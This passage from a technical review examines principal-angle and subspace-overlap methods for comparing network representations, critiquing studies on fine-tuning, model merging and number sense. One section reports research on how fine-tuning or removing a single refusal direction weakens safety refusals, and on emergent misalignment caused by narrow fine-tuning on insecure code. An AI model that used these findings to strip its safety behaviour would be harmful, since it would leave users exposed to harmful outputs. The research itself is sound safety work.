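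Prasanth K computed the differences between the adapted and original activations in six layers, trained new sparse autoencoders on those differences alone, and compared their feature directions with those of published autoencoders for the original model. Each autoencoder has 16,384 feature directions in a 3,584-dimensional space. Prasanth K took the 256 leading singular directions of each set of feature directions and computed the principal angles between the subspaces they span.

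The mean angle was 73.7°, and no angle was below 20°. Random subspaces would look much the same. For two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, random matrix theory predicts a mean angle of about 77° and a smallest angle of about 59°, so the measured subspaces are slightly closer than random ones. This similarity weakens Prasanth K's interpretation of the angles as evidence that adapters use a subspace geometrically separate from the original model's features.

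Results at different ranks are evidence against the two sets of features being separate. Prasanth K reports that the mean angle between them stayed within about 2° as the rank k ranged from 64 to 512, whereas for random subspaces it would fall from about 83° to 70°. At k = 64, the two sets were therefore roughly 10° closer than random subspaces would be.

Prasanth K also matched each new feature direction with the closest published one. The matches had an average cosine of 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with an expected value of about 0 for random directions, but that baseline applies to a single random pair. The best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.066, so the measured value is close to chance.

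A result close to chance does not establish that the adapters learned unrelated features, because two autoencoders trained separately on the original model might also have large angles between their leading subspaces. This is more likely if the singular values of their feature directions have no clear gap at 256. Prasanth K acknowledges that the study lacks this comparison.

Another argument for separation is that the published autoencoders reconstructed the activation differences poorly, with an error larger than the difference itself in every layer. The new autoencoders' error was 46–86% lower on held-out text. But the published autoencoders are designed for complete activations, including the average activation, which subtraction largely removes. A fairer test would reconstruct the original and adapted activations separately and then subtract the reconstructions.

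Linear CKA between the original and adapted activations was above 0.93 in every case. This is compatible with a small change in unfamiliar directions, because CKA gives weak directions little weight. The adapted models produced the same outputs as the original on test prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the differences affected behaviour.

### Similar neurons in misaligned models

Large angles matter more clearly in practice when researchers try to combine models. Gain, Ekbal and Singh (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B to translate from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for each language. They then merged the copies' weights, which avoids training one model on all the data.

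Merging the separate models mostly failed. Unmerged, they averaged 51.6 on chrF, which scores a translation out of 100 by comparing its character sequences with those of a reference translation. One of the better merging methods averaged 23.7, about the same as the model before fine-tuning. Merging worked much better for models that translated from the four languages into English.

Gain and colleagues first checked whether the models used different neurons. For each layer, they listed how often each MLP neuron was active and took the cosine between the lists from two models. In the middle and upper layers, this cosine was typically above 0.98.

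This cosine has a high baseline because activation rates can't be negative. If neurons are active 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two unrelated lists of activation rates have a cosine of about 0.96. The observed cosine of 0.98 is consistent with the models sharing neurons, but it's weaker evidence than it seems.

Next, Gain and colleagues compared row subspaces. They averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each translation, centred the results and computed principal angles between the leading subspaces. This comparison makes sense because all the models started from the same weights, so each neuron in one model has a natural counterpart in the others. The median angles were large in the upper layers.

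Neurons can be active equally often in two models and still produce different leading directions. Suppose two neurons respond to four inputs as follows:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Model B | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |

Each neuron is positive on half the inputs in both models, so the cosine between the models' activation rates is 1. But the two neurons rise and fall together in model A, while in model B one rises as the other falls. The leading row directions are therefore (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are perpendicular, so the rank-1 overlap is 0. Gain and colleagues also took their two measurements from different parts of the network, the activation rates from MLP neurons and the angles from hidden states.

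The angles are hard to interpret further because Gain and colleagues plot the medians without giving their values and do not state the rank kept. The rank matters because the median angle between random subspaces is close to 90° at low ranks but only 45° when the rank is half the number of dimensions.

Their CKA results, which don't depend on a choice of rank, support the same conclusion. Between models trained for different target languages, the average CKA on the translated text was 0.69–0.89 in the second-to-last layer but only 0.10–0.25 in the last. On the English source text, it was still above 0.95 in the last layer. The models therefore represented the shared input similarly and diverged when producing different languages. A rotation of neuron space can't explain this divergence, because rotations don't change CKA.

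Gain and colleagues also replaced the merged model's last five layers with those of the model for the target language, which raised the average chrF score from 23.7 to 36.4. Replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 25.0. The upper layers matter, but this doesn't show that misaligned subspaces are the cause. The replacement layers had also been trained to write the target language, which could help for other reasons.

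### Shifts that centring hides

Centring can conceal a change that affects every input. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, so that the new matrix is

X₁ = X₀ + 1cᵀ,

where 1 is a column of ones. The average activation also moves by c, so subtracting the averages gives exactly the same centred matrix as before. The row and column overlaps, every canonical correlation and linear CKA are all 1. The centred drift matrix is zero, because every row of D was the same.

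The next layer may still behave differently. For example, if one of its ReLU neurons normally receives values between −1 and 1, it outputs zero for some inputs, but if the shift raises every value by 2, the neuron is active for all of them. Adjusting the neuron's bias could cancel this effect, so ignoring offsets makes sense when studying what information a layer contains, but less so when predicting whether a fine-tuned model will behave as before.

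The distance between average activations measures the shift directly. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and several other institutions used this distance to compare fine-tuning methods. Their own method penalizes changes to the strongest directions of the weight matrices, which limits how far those directions rotate. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, then collected one hidden vector for each prompt from twelve benchmarks. For method m, the centroid drift on a benchmark is

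‖μₘ − μ₀‖,

where μₘ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the fine-tuned and original models.

On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the new method kept the averages among the closest to the original. Ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that reweight the training signal often moved them further. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the reweighting method that scales each token's gradient by the probability the model gives that token, caused the largest shifts. The pattern was less consistent for the other two models. The plots show the shifts in the plane of the first two principal components, where distances can be smaller than in the full space but never larger.

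Dynamic Fine-Tuning moved the centroids furthest but caused the least forgetting. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B lost an average of 3.5 percentage points of accuracy with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, 4.6 with the rotation-preserving method and 6.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. Centroid drift detects a change that centred measures miss, but it doesn't indicate whether the change is harmful.

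Leaving the activations uncentred creates a different problem. If μ is the average activation and C is the covariance (dividing by n), then

XᵀX/n = C + μμᵀ.

Suppose the mean activation μ has a squared length of 100 and the variance is at most 1 in every direction. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the leading direction of the uncentred matrix is then within 0.6° of μ, so the rank-1 overlap between two checkpoints mostly measures whether the mean still points the same way. It is insensitive to changes in the mean's length or in the directions along which individual inputs differ.

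This may partly explain the overlap near 1 that Dong and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, because the procedure they describe has no centring step. Uncentred activations suit their purpose, since the gradient XᵀG_Y also depends on the average. But their rank-1 result is weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved the differences between inputs. Reporting centroid drift alongside a centred overlap would separate a shift in the average from a change in those differences.

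## Looking for a separate safety subspace

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken the refusals. Some defences try to prevent this by finding and protecting the directions responsible for safe behaviour. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such directions form a separate subspace in a model's weights or activations, and found no evidence that they do. Their activation results count against a large block of strong directions reserved for harmful prompts, but the measure would probably miss a safety signal that occupies only one or two directions.

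### Harmful and useful prompts

The experiments used five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations in three versions of a model:

- the aligned model, which is the developer's instruction-tuned release
- the aligned model after fine-tuning on useful data, a set of 20,000 maths problems from MetaMathQA
- the aligned model after fine-tuning on contaminated data, a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails

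They ran three sets of 5,000 prompts through each version. One set contained useful prompts, which were competition problems from the MATH dataset. The other two contained harmful prompts, one from the test portion of BeaverTails and the other from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state of the last generated token in every layer.

They then computed the overlap between the row subspaces for each pair of prompt sets. They chose each subspace's rank to retain a share η of the sum of squared singular values, and repeated the comparison for many values of η. The two subspaces can therefore have different ranks. The overlap score divides by the smaller rank, and the chance baseline is the larger rank divided by the number of neurons. The main results average the scores over layers between 65% and 90% of the way through the model.

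If harmful prompts activated a distinct subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than either does with the maths problems. They did not do so consistently, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the maths problems. All pairs exceeded the chance baseline. The overlaps appear only as curves, whose shapes varied more between models than between kinds of prompt.

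Ponkshe and colleagues found that the result held in each layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and that it still held in that model when they replaced the maths problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals. It also held in two Qwen models when they used earlier tokens.

The weight-space experiments gave similar results. Ponkshe and colleagues found the leading directions of the difference between the aligned and base models' weights. Restricting a fine-tuning update to these directions preserved more of its effect than restricting it to random ones, whether the update taught maths or harmful behaviour. Removing them from a contaminated update reduced maths accuracy and harmfulness together. The leading directions of the useful and harmful updates also overlapped more with each other than with those of the alignment update.

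The effects on harmfulness and maths accuracy were not always as symmetrical as the paper's summary suggests. In Llama-2-7B, keeping the leading half of the alignment directions preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21–25% for random directions. For maths accuracy, the figures were 60% and 50%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the advantage over random directions was about the same for both measures.

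### One direction in a hundred

Subspace overlap is an average over many directions, so it is a poor test for a signal in only one. At k = 100, replacing one direction with a perpendicular one lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.99. Even if every harmful prompt set shared a safety direction that useful prompts lacked, that direction would add only 0.01 to the overlap between harmful sets.

Differences in subject matter can easily hide a contribution of this size. Suppose two harmful sets share the safety direction and 60 others, while a harmful set and the maths problems share 62 directions, none of them related to safety. The overlaps are then 0.61 and 0.62, so the two harmful sets look slightly less alike than the harmful set and the maths problems, even though the safety direction exists.

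Varying η doesn't solve the problem. A single direction can make a large difference when the rank is small, but a small rank leaves out weak directions. If the safety direction has the j-th largest variance in both sets, it enters the comparison only when both ranks reach j, so its contribution is at most 1/j. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same point about principal components in general.

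Unequal ranks also make the overlaps harder to compare. In a model with 1,536 neurons per layer, suppose the maths problems need 400 directions to reach the threshold and each harmful set needs 100. The overlap expected by chance is 400/1,536, or 0.26, between maths and harmful prompts, but only 0.07 between the two harmful sets. The raw overlap could then be higher between maths and harmful prompts even if the two harmful sets had more in common beyond chance. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts with the same format and topics would help, since BeaverTails and ToxiGen differ in many ways besides their relation to maths.

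### A difference between averages

A subspace comparison can miss even a strong safety signal if that signal is a difference between the average activations of the two prompt sets. Centring each set separately removes this difference, just as it removes a uniform shift from fine-tuning, but a linear classifier can still use it to tell the prompts apart.

Ponkshe and colleagues do not describe centring the activations. Without centring, the difference between the two sets' average activations affects the comparison, but often only slightly. If the average activation accounts for 90% of the sum of squares in each set, every threshold up to η = 0.9 keeps a single direction close to that average. If the second average differs from the first by a perpendicular vector a fifth of the first's length, their squared cosine is 1/1.04, so the overlap is about 0.96.

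Researchers often look for safety directions in differences between average activations. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that screen text for harmful content, builds its safety subspace from a matrix of harmful and benign activations, with each group centred separately. It then appends up to 32 enlarged copies of the difference between the group averages to the matrix, so that this difference dominates the leading singular vectors. This guarantees that the safety direction ranks highly, whatever its natural variance.

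There is good evidence that a linear classifier can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to separate safe from unsafe concepts in several domains. *When Safety Becomes an Outlier* (2026) found that probes could readily distinguish 300 harmful prompts from 300 benign ones in different versions of Llama-3-8B, even though the versions differed in how safe their outputs were.

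*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested whether a model still distinguishes harmful from benign prompts after fine-tuning that damages its refusals. It trained a probe on the original model and applied the same probe to the damaged one. In Llama models, the probe's AUROC was 0.892–0.997, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random benign one.

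These probes do not show that safety training created the distinction. Probes on base models without that training separated the same prompts almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.907–0.944, compared with 0.946–0.976 for the aligned versions. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts reached 0.834–0.846. Much of what the probes detect is therefore probably the prompts' subject matter, which a model can represent without any tendency to refuse.

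Interventions give stronger evidence about refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Ponkshe and colleagues, found a direction that controls refusal. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, confirmed that one direction is enough to control refusals from safety training, but found that several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions did not reliably capture all the directions that could control them.

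### What the overlaps rule out

The overlap result supports the conclusion that harmful prompts have no large, high-variance subspace to themselves in the models and layers tested. If 20 of the 100 leading directions belonged exclusively to harmful prompts, the harmful sets would have an advantage of 0.20, which would be much easier to detect. The result does not support the stronger claim in the paper's discussion that language models "do not internally separate" safe and unsafe activation modes, because a separation along one direction, or between averages, could produce the same overlaps.

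Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim in an appendix. They accept that steering a model along a particular direction can control refusal at a given layer and checkpoint, but dispute that this direction belongs to a stable subspace that uniquely encodes safety and that developers can edit without affecting useful abilities. The title of the version published in 2026 also changes "not distinct" to the narrower "not linearly distinct".

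The activation overlaps only partly test this claim. They compare different prompts within the same model, so they don't show whether fine-tuning moves a safety direction. They also don't test whether editing the direction harms other abilities. The weight-space experiments test this more directly, though only for directions taken from the alignment update.

Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that subspace-based defences may face fundamental limits, but one such defence has worked well. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang et al. (2026) used it when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems. It reduced the average harmful score to 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, while maths accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.0%.

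The defence does not need safety to have its own subspace. Part of it uses a few hundred harmful prompts to restrict weight changes that would shift the model's activations on such prompts. When *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* removed this restriction, the harmful score rose to 52.0%, but accuracy rose only to 28.6%. The model could therefore learn the maths task almost as well without the blocked changes. This is possible even when useful and harmful prompts overlap heavily, because the model can learn using the directions that remain available.

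### Overlap at rank 2

A smaller subspace reduces the dilution problem because at k = 2, a single shared direction contributes 0.5 to the overlap. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) compared five categories of refused request, including copyright violations and deception. They gave the model each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, then found the two leading directions of the differences in activation for each category.

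The initial overlaps were high, largely because all categories shared directions related to the decision to refuse or comply. Sharma and colleagues removed the two directions whose scores correlated most strongly with that decision and measured the overlaps again. The average overlap was then 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random subspaces.

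They also removed each category's original two-dimensional subspace from the activations and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed. The preference changed nearly as much for other categories as for the category whose subspace was removed. In Llama-3-8B, the average change, measured as a difference in log-probability, was 4.1 for the same category and 3.7 for the others. Removing random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller.

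Overlap did not reliably predict the size of these effects. The correlation between overlap and the effect on another category was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, and Mistral-Small-24B showed a qualitatively different trend. Removing category A's subspace could also affect B much more than removing B's subspace affected A. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. Sharma and colleagues found that a category's effect on others also tended to depend on how closely its subspace aligned with the decision directions.

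### Shared shifts in emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narrow fine-tuning of this kind changes a model's activations on unrelated prompts in the same way as on the training prompts.

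They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA, on risky financial advice or insecure code. They evaluated the models on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark or 1,414 general user questions. For each prompt, they subtracted the activation before fine-tuning from the activation after it, taking activations either at the last token or averaged over the prompt.

Let μ be the average change on the training prompts, and let v₁, …, vₖ be the leading principal components of those changes. Zhang and colleagues approximated the change x on an evaluation prompt by

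x̂ = μ + Σⱼ⟨x − μ, vⱼ⟩vⱼ,

and computed the cosine between x̂ and x. For the last token, this cosine increased steadily with k and reached about 0.7–0.9 at k = 128. It was consistently higher in layer 32, halfway through the model, than in the last layer.

The cosine reflects both the average shift, μ, and the directions in which individual shifts vary. If x has a cosine of 0.7 with μ, the approximation scores 0.7 even if the principal components contribute nothing. The increase with k shows that they do contribute, but the common shift also matters. When Zhang and colleagues added μ to the original evaluation activations in layer 32, they moved closer to the activations after fine-tuning. There were some exceptions in the last layer.

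A shared shift may not be specific to misalignment. Fine-tuning on good financial advice might also move activations on training and evaluation prompts in similar directions, for example by changing the style of the answers. The activation analysis does not include this comparison. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on highly rated and poorly rated answers to the same chemistry questions. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the poorly rated answers caused more. Comparing activation shifts between those models would be a useful control.

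### Predicting shifts and predicting behaviour

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether overlap before fine-tuning predicts which evaluation prompts will shift like the training prompts. They computed the k leading directions of the original model's activations on the training prompts. For each evaluation prompt, they subtracted the training average from its activation and measured the fraction of the resulting vector's length that lay in those directions. They then predicted the cosine between x̂ and x from this fraction by fitting a curve that levels off. The table gives the average R², with random directions as a control.

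| Layer | k | Last token | Last token, random directions | Average over prompt | Average over prompt, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 128 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 128 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The relationship is strong only for the last token in layer 32. Random directions are a weak control because they don't reflect the data's covariance. Directions from unrelated prompts would test whether the relationship depends on the training prompts specifically.

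The overlap predicts changes in activations, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it also predicts how harmful the answers become. They did predict harmlessness scores after fine-tuning, but they used the squared projections of the evaluation prompts' original activations onto 150 random directions. The cross-validated R² was 0.22–0.52. The directions were unrelated to the training data, so this mainly shows that some questions are more likely than others to elicit harmful answers.

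*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It measured the cosine distance between each evaluation prompt's activation in the base model and the average activation for the training prompts, and found that this distance predicted how "evil" the answers were after fine-tuning.

Researchers can test a subspace causally if they choose it for its relation to behaviour instead of its variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found such a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by contrasting its activations on responses associated with different personas. Four unrelated domains shared a small subspace, with an overlap 657 times that of random subspaces. Removing the shared subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same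 rank had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. This is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' view that safety-related directions are hard to edit in isolation. But that behaviour was harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that the same intervention would prevent a model from learning something useful.

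## Subspaces for single variables during training

Comparing whole activation subspaces can miss a signal that occupies only one or two directions, as the safety experiments showed. Researchers who know which variables they are looking for can instead fit a small subspace to each of two variables and track the angle between the subspaces during training.

Both subspaces belong to the same layer at the same checkpoint, so rotating the whole layer leaves the angle unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare the angle across networks that have no neurons in common, which they can't do with ordinary row comparisons. But the angle doesn't show whether either subspace has moved since an earlier checkpoint, because the two can move together.

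### Numerosity and proportion

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to image networks that had never learned to count. The 18,000 images of white and black dots varied in numerosity, which is the total number of dots (1 to 30), and proportion, which is the share that are white.

To find the numerosity subspace, they averaged a layer's activations over all images with the same numerosity, whatever the proportion. This gave 30 average vectors, which they centred and reduced to their leading principal components. They did the same for proportion, using seven bins, and computed θ₁, the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces.

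They kept one numerosity component and two proportion components in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and two of each in eleven other architectures. In most cases these components explained over 90% of the variance of the averages. They used the same number of components before and after training because adding a component can reduce the smallest angle but never increase it. For example, suppose numerosity varies along neuron 1, while proportion varies strongly along neuron 2 and very weakly along neuron 1. The smallest angle between the two subspaces is 90° with one proportion component and 0° with two.

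The angle was larger after training on natural images in all 12 architectures. On average it rose from 8° to 27°, and the largest value after training was 40°, so the subspaces remained far from perpendicular. Ten of the architectures had only one network each, so the smallest increases, such as 18.1° to 18.8°, are uninformative.

Cho and colleagues also measured how much the responses to different combinations of numerosity and proportion overlap. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the responses for each combination, scored the overlap between distributions from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical), and averaged the scores. This response overlap, which is unrelated to subspace overlap, fell in all 12 architectures.

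The table shows how AlexNet's results depended on its training. In self-supervised training, the network learned to match two altered views of the same image, without labels. Joint accuracy is how often a linear decoder identified both quantities, out of 195 combinations. The last column shows how much a numerosity decoder's average error grew, in dots, when the researchers removed the proportion subspace.

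| Training | Smallest angle | Response overlap | Joint accuracy | Added numerosity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.28 | 10.4% | 3.22 |
| Photographs, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.08 | 17.5% | 1.97 |
| Photographs, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.57 | 1.1% | Not meaningful |
| Photographs, self-supervised | 46.8° | 0.07 | 12.3% | 1.13 |
| Random noise, self-supervised | 1.6° | 0.56 | 2.9% | Not meaningful |
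| Striped gratings, self-supervised | 35.5° | 0.21 | 9.7% | 2.38 |
| Computer-generated patterns, self-supervised | 58.3° | 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.65 |

The two missing values are for networks whose decoders did no better than a constant guess. Computer-generated patterns produced the largest angle, so separation did not require natural photographs. Training with shuffled labels reduced the angle, so training does not separate the quantities automatically.

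A simple model suggests why the angle starts small. Suppose each white dot adds a vector w to the activations and each black dot adds a vector b, and every numerosity appears equally often with every proportion. The average activation then changes with numerosity along w + b and with proportion along w − b, so

cos θ = |‖w‖² − ‖b‖²| / (‖w + b‖ ‖w − b‖).

If the layer barely responds to black dots, the angle is close to 0°. If w and b are perpendicular, the angle is 37° when white dots have three times the effect of black dots and 90° when the effects are equal. Training could therefore widen the angle just by making the responses to the two colours more equal. Cho and colleagues measured this imbalance in AlexNet, so comparing their measurements with the angles could test this explanation.

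The model also shows why the angle alone is not enough. If w and b have equal length and are nearly parallel, the angle is 90°, but w − b is so short that a little noise would hide the proportion. Response overlap would detect this problem.

### Does a larger angle help?

Cho and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could tell which of two images had the higher proportion of white dots. In the hardest pairs, the image with the higher proportion had fewer white dots. Accuracy on these pairs was 49.9% for an untrained AlexNet and 60.6% for one trained on labelled photographs.

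Training increases both the angle and the accuracy, but this doesn't mean one causes the other. Among the 12 networks trained on natural images, the published figures give a correlation of only −0.05 between the angle and accuracy on the hardest pairs. For example, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored 95.0% with an angle of 20.6°, while PoolFormer-S24 scored 74.4% with an angle of 39.8°.

To test this more directly, Cho and colleagues deformed the activations of trained networks to change the smallest angle by up to 15° in either direction. Increasing the angle made decoders of one quantity less vulnerable to the removal of the other's subspace, but barely changed their accuracy before the removal. Spreading out the responses to each combination, which increases response overlap, made the decoders less accurate and more vulnerable.

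The effect on vulnerability follows largely from the geometry. If a decoder reads numerosity along a direction at angle θ to the proportion subspace, removing that subspace leaves sin²θ of the signal, which is 1% at 5.8° and 27% at 31.6°. The small effect on accuracy is also expected, because the researchers refitted the decoders after each deformation. The experiment shows that the angle matters to a fixed readout, but it doesn't show that a decoder can learn to read a quantity more easily when the angle is larger.

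Even the link between the angle and vulnerability holds for only one of the quantities in AlexNet, numerosity. Across the eight training states with meaningful decoders, the correlation between the angle and the added error, calculated from the published averages, is −0.91 for numerosity but +0.32 for proportion.

### Five hidden processes

Shai and colleagues studied variables that never appear directly in a network's input. Their data came from five random processes running side by side, each with a hidden state that changes at every step. At each step, three processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. The five symbols combine into a single token, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. A small transformer received only the tokens and learned to predict the next one.

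The best prediction depends on what the earlier tokens reveal about each hidden state. This information varies in two dimensions for each process. A network that tracks the five processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that represents every joint combination needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 directions accounted for 95% of the variance, which strongly favours separate tracking.

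The activations could span ten dimensions without representing the five processes in perpendicular planes, so Shai and colleagues found a subspace for each process. For each one, they varied its symbols while holding those of the other four fixed, then centred the resulting activations. They repeated this for many settings of the fixed symbols, pooled the centred activations and took the leading principal components.

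Cho and colleagues instead average over the other variable. Suppose a neuron's response increases with numerosity when most dots are white and decreases when most are black. Averaging over proportion could cancel the two trends, but varying numerosity at a fixed proportion would preserve them.

When the processes depend on one another, a researcher can't vary one while holding the others fixed. Shai and colleagues suggest instead using linear regression to predict the information about each hidden state from the activations. The regression coefficients for a process then span its subspace. They point out that an accurate regression is not evidence of orthogonality, because two overlapping subspaces can both support accurate readouts.

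For the independent processes, they tracked the subspace overlap (the mean squared cosine) for all ten pairs of processes during training. The overlaps began high and fell markedly for every pair, but only when they kept two components per process. They plotted the overlaps but didn't give values. Two random planes in the network's 120-dimensional residual stream have an expected overlap of 0.017.

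The theory predicts two dimensions per process, which justifies choosing k = 2 without a variance threshold. Later components carried little variance, but subspace overlap counts them as much as the leading ones. For example, two processes with perpendicular leading planes and two shared, very weak directions would have an overlap of 0 at k = 2 and 0.5 at k = 4.

Shai and colleagues also counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance. By the end of training, the counts for the five processes added up to 14, compared with 12 for all their activations pooled. They interpret the small difference as approximate orthogonality, but this test is weaker than the overlaps. For example, two lines 30° apart with equal variance need two dimensions to reach 95%, because the weaker principal direction holds 6.7% of the variance. The sum of the separate counts therefore equals the pooled count,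 although the overlap between the lines is 0.75.

### The closest pair or the average

The smallest angle depends on one pair of directions, so it gives little information about the rest of the subspaces. For two planes, the overlap can be anything from cos²θ₁/2 to cos²θ₁. In ResNet-50, the smallest angle between the numerosity and proportion subspaces rose from 0.4° to 24.9° during training. The overlap was therefore between 0.50 and 1.00 before training and between 0.41 and 0.82 afterwards, so it could have increased even though the smallest angle grew.

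AlexNet's numerosity subspace is a line, so there is only one principal angle, θ, and the overlap is exactly cos²θ. The overlap fell from 0.99 to 0.73 with training on labelled photographs. An overlap of 0.73 is equivalent to an angle of 31.6°, although the angle sounds like a much larger separation.

The smallest principal angle is the stricter test of complete separation because it reaches 90° only if every direction in one subspace is perpendicular to every direction in the other. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) uses it to measure the separation between the planes a network uses for two tasks. But a single shared direction makes the angle 0°, even if that direction carries little variance.

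An average can also hide the angles that matter for performance. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) found that the probability of assigning a signal to the wrong subspace depends more on the individual angles than on a distance that combines them. A pair of planes has only two principal angles, so there is little reason to report only their average.

### Checking that the network uses the subspace

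Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) combined subspace tracking with interventions on the network in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on several kinds of sequence, including rolls of a biased die, where each task is a different bias. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks supplied the rest.

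The average activations for the three common tasks define a plane. Yan and colleagues measured how much of the network's response to unfamiliar tasks lay in this plane. The share began high in every network. During training, it fell almost to zero in networks with many rare tasks but stayed high in those with few.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a share near zero is weak evidence by itself. In their 128-dimensional networks, a random vector has an expected share of only 0.016 in any plane. The fall from a high starting value is more informative because it shows that the separation developed during training.

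They then removed the plane from the activations. For dice and for Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before, this eliminated all the benefit that the networks gained from context on the common tasks, but only 12–13% of it on unfamiliar tasks. Removing a different subspace eliminated 96–100% of the benefit on unfamiliar tasks and 2–4% on common ones. This selective effect is a finding, but the subspace's orthogonality to the plane is not, because the researchers searched only among directions perpendicular to the plane.

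Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used interventions to find the subspaces. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is two months after April?" and looked for a few directions that encode the starting month. If the directions encode it, replacing the activations along them with those from the same question about October should change the model's answer to "December". In layer 18, replacing the activations along eight directions produced the intended answer in 93% of tests for months and 99% for weekdays.

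Feucht and colleagues fitted separate subspaces for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Around layer 18, subspaces for the same variable in different tasks were much closer to each other than random ones, as measured by the mean cosine. But the random baseline is too lenient, because each search started within the activations' leading principal components. Copying activations between tasks gave better evidence of a shared mechanism. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. They studied one finished model, but the same method could follow a variable across checkpoints.

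### Choosing the variables

Fitting subspaces to known variables avoids the dilution that affects whole-layer comparisons and gives the angle a clear meaning, but the angle depends on which variables the researcher chooses. In the dot model, if w and b are perpendicular and white dots have three times the effect of black ones, the angle between numerosity and proportion is 37°, so the layer looks partly entangled. If the researcher instead varies the numbers of white and black dots independently and fits a subspace to each, the angle is 90°, and the same layer looks perfectly separated.

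The choice of inputs also affects the angles. If images with more dots tend to have a higher proportion of white dots, the averages for each numerosity include some of the effect of proportion, which can make the angle between the two subspaces smaller. Using the same images at every checkpoint prevents a change in the dataset from being mistaken for a change in the network, but the angles are still biased.

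## Angles between weight subspaces

Unlike nearly every comparison so far, a comparison of weights does not depend on a choice of inputs. A researcher can take a weight matrix from two checkpoints and measure the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by their leading singular vectors, without running any prompts. Several recent studies of fine-tuning do this instead of measuring activations. This approach assumes that the directions that are important in the weights are also important in the data. When they are not, a large rotation can leave a layer's outputs almost unchanged, or a small one can change them substantially.

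### From weights to outputs

Suppose a layer multiplies its centred inputs X by a weight matrix W, giving outputs Y = XW. The singular value decomposition is

W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …,

where the matrix reads inputs along the directions aᵢ and writes outputs along the directions bᵢ. If training changes W to W + E and the inputs stay the same, the outputs change by XE. The average squared size of this change is

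tr(EᵀCE) = Σⱼ λⱼ‖Eᵀvⱼ‖²,

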